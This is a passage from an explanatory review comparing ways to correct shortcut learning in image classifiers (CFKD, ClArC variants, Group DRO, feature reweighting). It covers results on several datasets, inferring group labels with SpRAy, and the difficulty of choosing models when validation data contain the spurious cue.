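CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. Its lead over RR-ClArC was much smaller in worst-group accuracy. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, it did not help and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong, because judging them requires expertise in histology.

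Deep feature reweighting's low scores result mostly from the comparison's design. To give every method the same data, the researchers refitted the last layer on reused training images instead of held-out ones. On every dataset except Follicles, that left 32 images, eight per group. The biased network had usually memorised all of them, so the loss was near zero from the start, leaving little to correct. The method came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network had fitted only 81.6% of them. Group DRO may also have scored lower because it started with a network that already fitted its training data.

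CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher was an "oracle" network instead of a human expert. The oracle was trained on a version of the data in which the cue did not predict the label, so its judgements gave the corrected network information from unbiased data. A human expert might supply the same information, but checking four altered images for each of 1,000 originals would be a lot of work. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD and both co-wrote a follow-up in 2025. However, they searched extensively for good settings for the ClArC methods and ran CFKD mostly with its defaults.

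### Guessing the group labels

Four of the methods need group labels, and true labels would rarely be available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy). SpRAy calculates a map of what the network relied on in each image and groups images with similar maps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they plotted the images and marked the clusters by hand.

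Even so, they got no usable labels for four of the nine versions. These included both versions of CelebA Blond, where the plots often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. In the symmetric Smiling data, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. The table shows average group accuracy, first with true labels and then with inferred labels.

| Dataset | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
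|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

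Most scores fell, and worst-group accuracy sometimes fell much further. On Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy dropped from 75.6% to 38.6% for Group DRO and from 65.3% to 32.2% for P-ClArC. Some scores rose, which worse labels cannot explain. RR-ClArC's score differed by seven points on the symmetric Squares data, even though the inferred labels were almost perfect. Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of settings.

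### Choosing a model when the validation data share the cue

As with Colored MNIST, a validation set that contains the shortcut favours models that use it. Delzer and Bender chose their uncorrected networks by ordinary validation accuracy. On the symmetric Camelyon17 data, the chosen network scored 99.0% in validation but 55.3% on test images where the cue no longer predicted the label.

Shrestha and colleagues studied how much the makeup of the validation data matters. With $p_g$ for group $g$'s share of the training data, they scored each model by

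$$\text{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the score is accuracy on data as skewed as the training set. With $\alpha=0$, it is average group accuracy, and negative values give the rare groups the most weight. In the frog data, the background-only model's score falls from 98% at $\alpha=1$ to 2% at $\alpha=-1$, while the model that classifies by the animal stays at 95%. The background-only model scores higher, and is therefore selected, when $\alpha$ is above about 0.76.

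On CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. Accuracy on blond men varied most for group weighting, Group DRO and RUBi, three of the four methods that had clearly beaten ordinary training there, so their advantage depends partly on having suitable validation data. LfF was also sensitive to its settings. With the published ones, it reached 86% on blond men but did badly on everyone else.

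Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose when to stop training without cue labels. On six datasets, they compared several stopping rules with an ideal rule that uses worst-group accuracy on the test set. Compared with the ideal rule, stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average. Stopping at the highest *worst-class* accuracy, which requires only class labels, lowered it by 1.8 points.

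This works if the shortcut hurts one class more than the other, as in CelebA, where a biased model misses many blond faces. It would fail on the frog data, where the background model is right 98% of the time for both frogs and birds, so its worst-class accuracy is higher than the better model's 95%. In the experiments, the rule helped most on CheXpert, where it reduced the loss from 30.9 points to 0.4. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with a spurious correlation but little class imbalance, the losses under the two rules were nearly the same, at 1.5 and 1.9 points.

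Group labels do not help much if the validation set contains only two images from a rare group. Accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that recognises 30% of such images gets both right 9% of the time, so about two out of 20 such models would score 100% on that group.

When Delzer and Bender tuned P-ClArC, validation results did not reliably identify the settings that did best on the test. On the asymmetric Blond data, projecting after the first layer did best in validation, but projecting after the sixth did best on the test. On Follicles, the selected model scored 76.6% on the test, while one that differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction scored 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on Follicles with inferred labels, choosing models by validation score worked no better than choosing at random. Group DRO and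 deep feature reweighting have few settings to tune, so chance had less effect on which model was selected.

CFKD uses a different criterion, the share of altered images that the teacher accepts as members of the new class. This share should rise as the network relies more on the signal. The measure needs no cue labels or conflicting validation images, but it depends on the quality of the teacher and the generated images.

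For the other methods, a developer has to find more conflicting examples. If a model's true accuracy on a rare group is 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 35 percentage points with two images, 18 with eight and 5 with a hundred. Even a hundred images are barely enough to tell apart two models that differ by ten points, and many of the gains in these comparisons are smaller than that.
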